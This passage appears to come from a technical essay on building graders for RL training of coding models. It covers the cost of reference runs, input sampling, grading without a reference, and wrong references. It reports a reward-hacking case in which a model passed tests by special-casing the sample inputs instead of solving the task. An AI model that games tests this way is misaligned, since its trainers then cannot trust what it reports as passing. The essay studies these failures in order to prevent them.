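A reference that takes 10 milliseconds per input needs 10 seconds for 1,000 inputs. Deng and colleagues default to 16 attempts at each task in a training step. If all 16 attempts share the same inputs, the reference runs once on each input and takes 10 seconds. If every attempt gets fresh inputs, the reference takes 160 seconds. Running the submissions adds 80 seconds in either case if each is twice as fast as the reference, for totals of 90 and 240 seconds.

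Reflection AI's training produced over 100 million attempts in four weeks, many of them on tasks other than programming. If every attempt had required its own 10 seconds of reference time, the total would have been a billion seconds, or about 413 processor cores running for the whole four weeks. Sharing the reference results within each group of 16 attempts would cut that to 26 cores. Both figures are small compared with the 10,500 graphics processors that the company used. But if the reference took 10 seconds per input, the figures would be 413,000 and 26,000 cores, and the grader would need fewer inputs or stored outputs.

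Choosing the inputs once and storing the reference's outputs for all of training takes the least compute, but a bug those inputs miss will never be penalized. A reasonable compromise is to draw new inputs each time a task comes up and share them among that group's attempts. This is also fairer than drawing inputs separately for each attempt, since an attempt could then lose to the rest of its group merely because its inputs were harder.

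Stored outputs stay valid as long as the reference does not change, but stored timings may not. Chambon and colleagues had to correct theirs for changes in the speed of their testing service.

### Tasks without a reference

A request to speed up existing code comes with a reference, but a request for a fast program described only in words may not. Without a reference, the grader can compare the attempts with each other. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) did this during training on 32 tasks that had only two or three tests each. The system generated five new inputs from each task's description and ran the attempts that had passed on them. When the attempts disagreed, another model wrote more tests. The system adopted these tests only if the faulty attempt now failed, known good solutions still passed, and the task had not changed.

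In one task, the sample inputs were 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. Both numbers are one less than a power of two, and the model learned to return 1 for every such number, which is wrong for 15. Adding tests reduced the share of attempts that passed without solving the task from 22.3% to 2.1%.

The system didn't need a reference to find these disagreements, but it ran a reference solution to get the right outputs for the new tests. Without a reference solution, somebody has to decide which attempt is right, and a mistake the attempts share may go unnoticed.

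The choice of inputs also matters. The tool in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) picks one of several generated programs and runs a coverage-guided fuzzer on it to produce inputs for comparing them all. Those inputs should reach most of the chosen program's branches, but they may miss a faulty special case that exists only in another program.

### When the reference is wrong

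A fast path has to reproduce the reference's bugs, so the grader should reject one that corrects them. But if the task is to follow a written description that the reference contradicts, a grader that compares outputs with the reference will reject correct code, and training will teach the model to repeat the reference's mistake.

A reference can also fail tests because of where it runs. The 40 programs in Ye and colleagues' study came with 39,857 tests, but the originals passed only 18,642 in the researchers' environment. The researchers left out the rest. If they had counted every test, a port that matched its original perfectly would have scored about 47%.

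Reflection AI looks for unfair graders with an agent that checks whether the task description justifies everything the tests require. Where practical, the agent writes a different solution that fits the description and sees whether the tests reject it. Another agent looks for tests that are too lenient by writing incomplete solutions that they might accept. When every attempt at a task fails, Reflection AI also reviews whether the task is hard or the grader is broken.

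A simpler warning sign for a fast-path grader is several attempts that agree with each other but differ from f on the same input. When that happens, someone should check f. The attempts may share a mistake, but a person can often work out the correct answer for one small input by hand.
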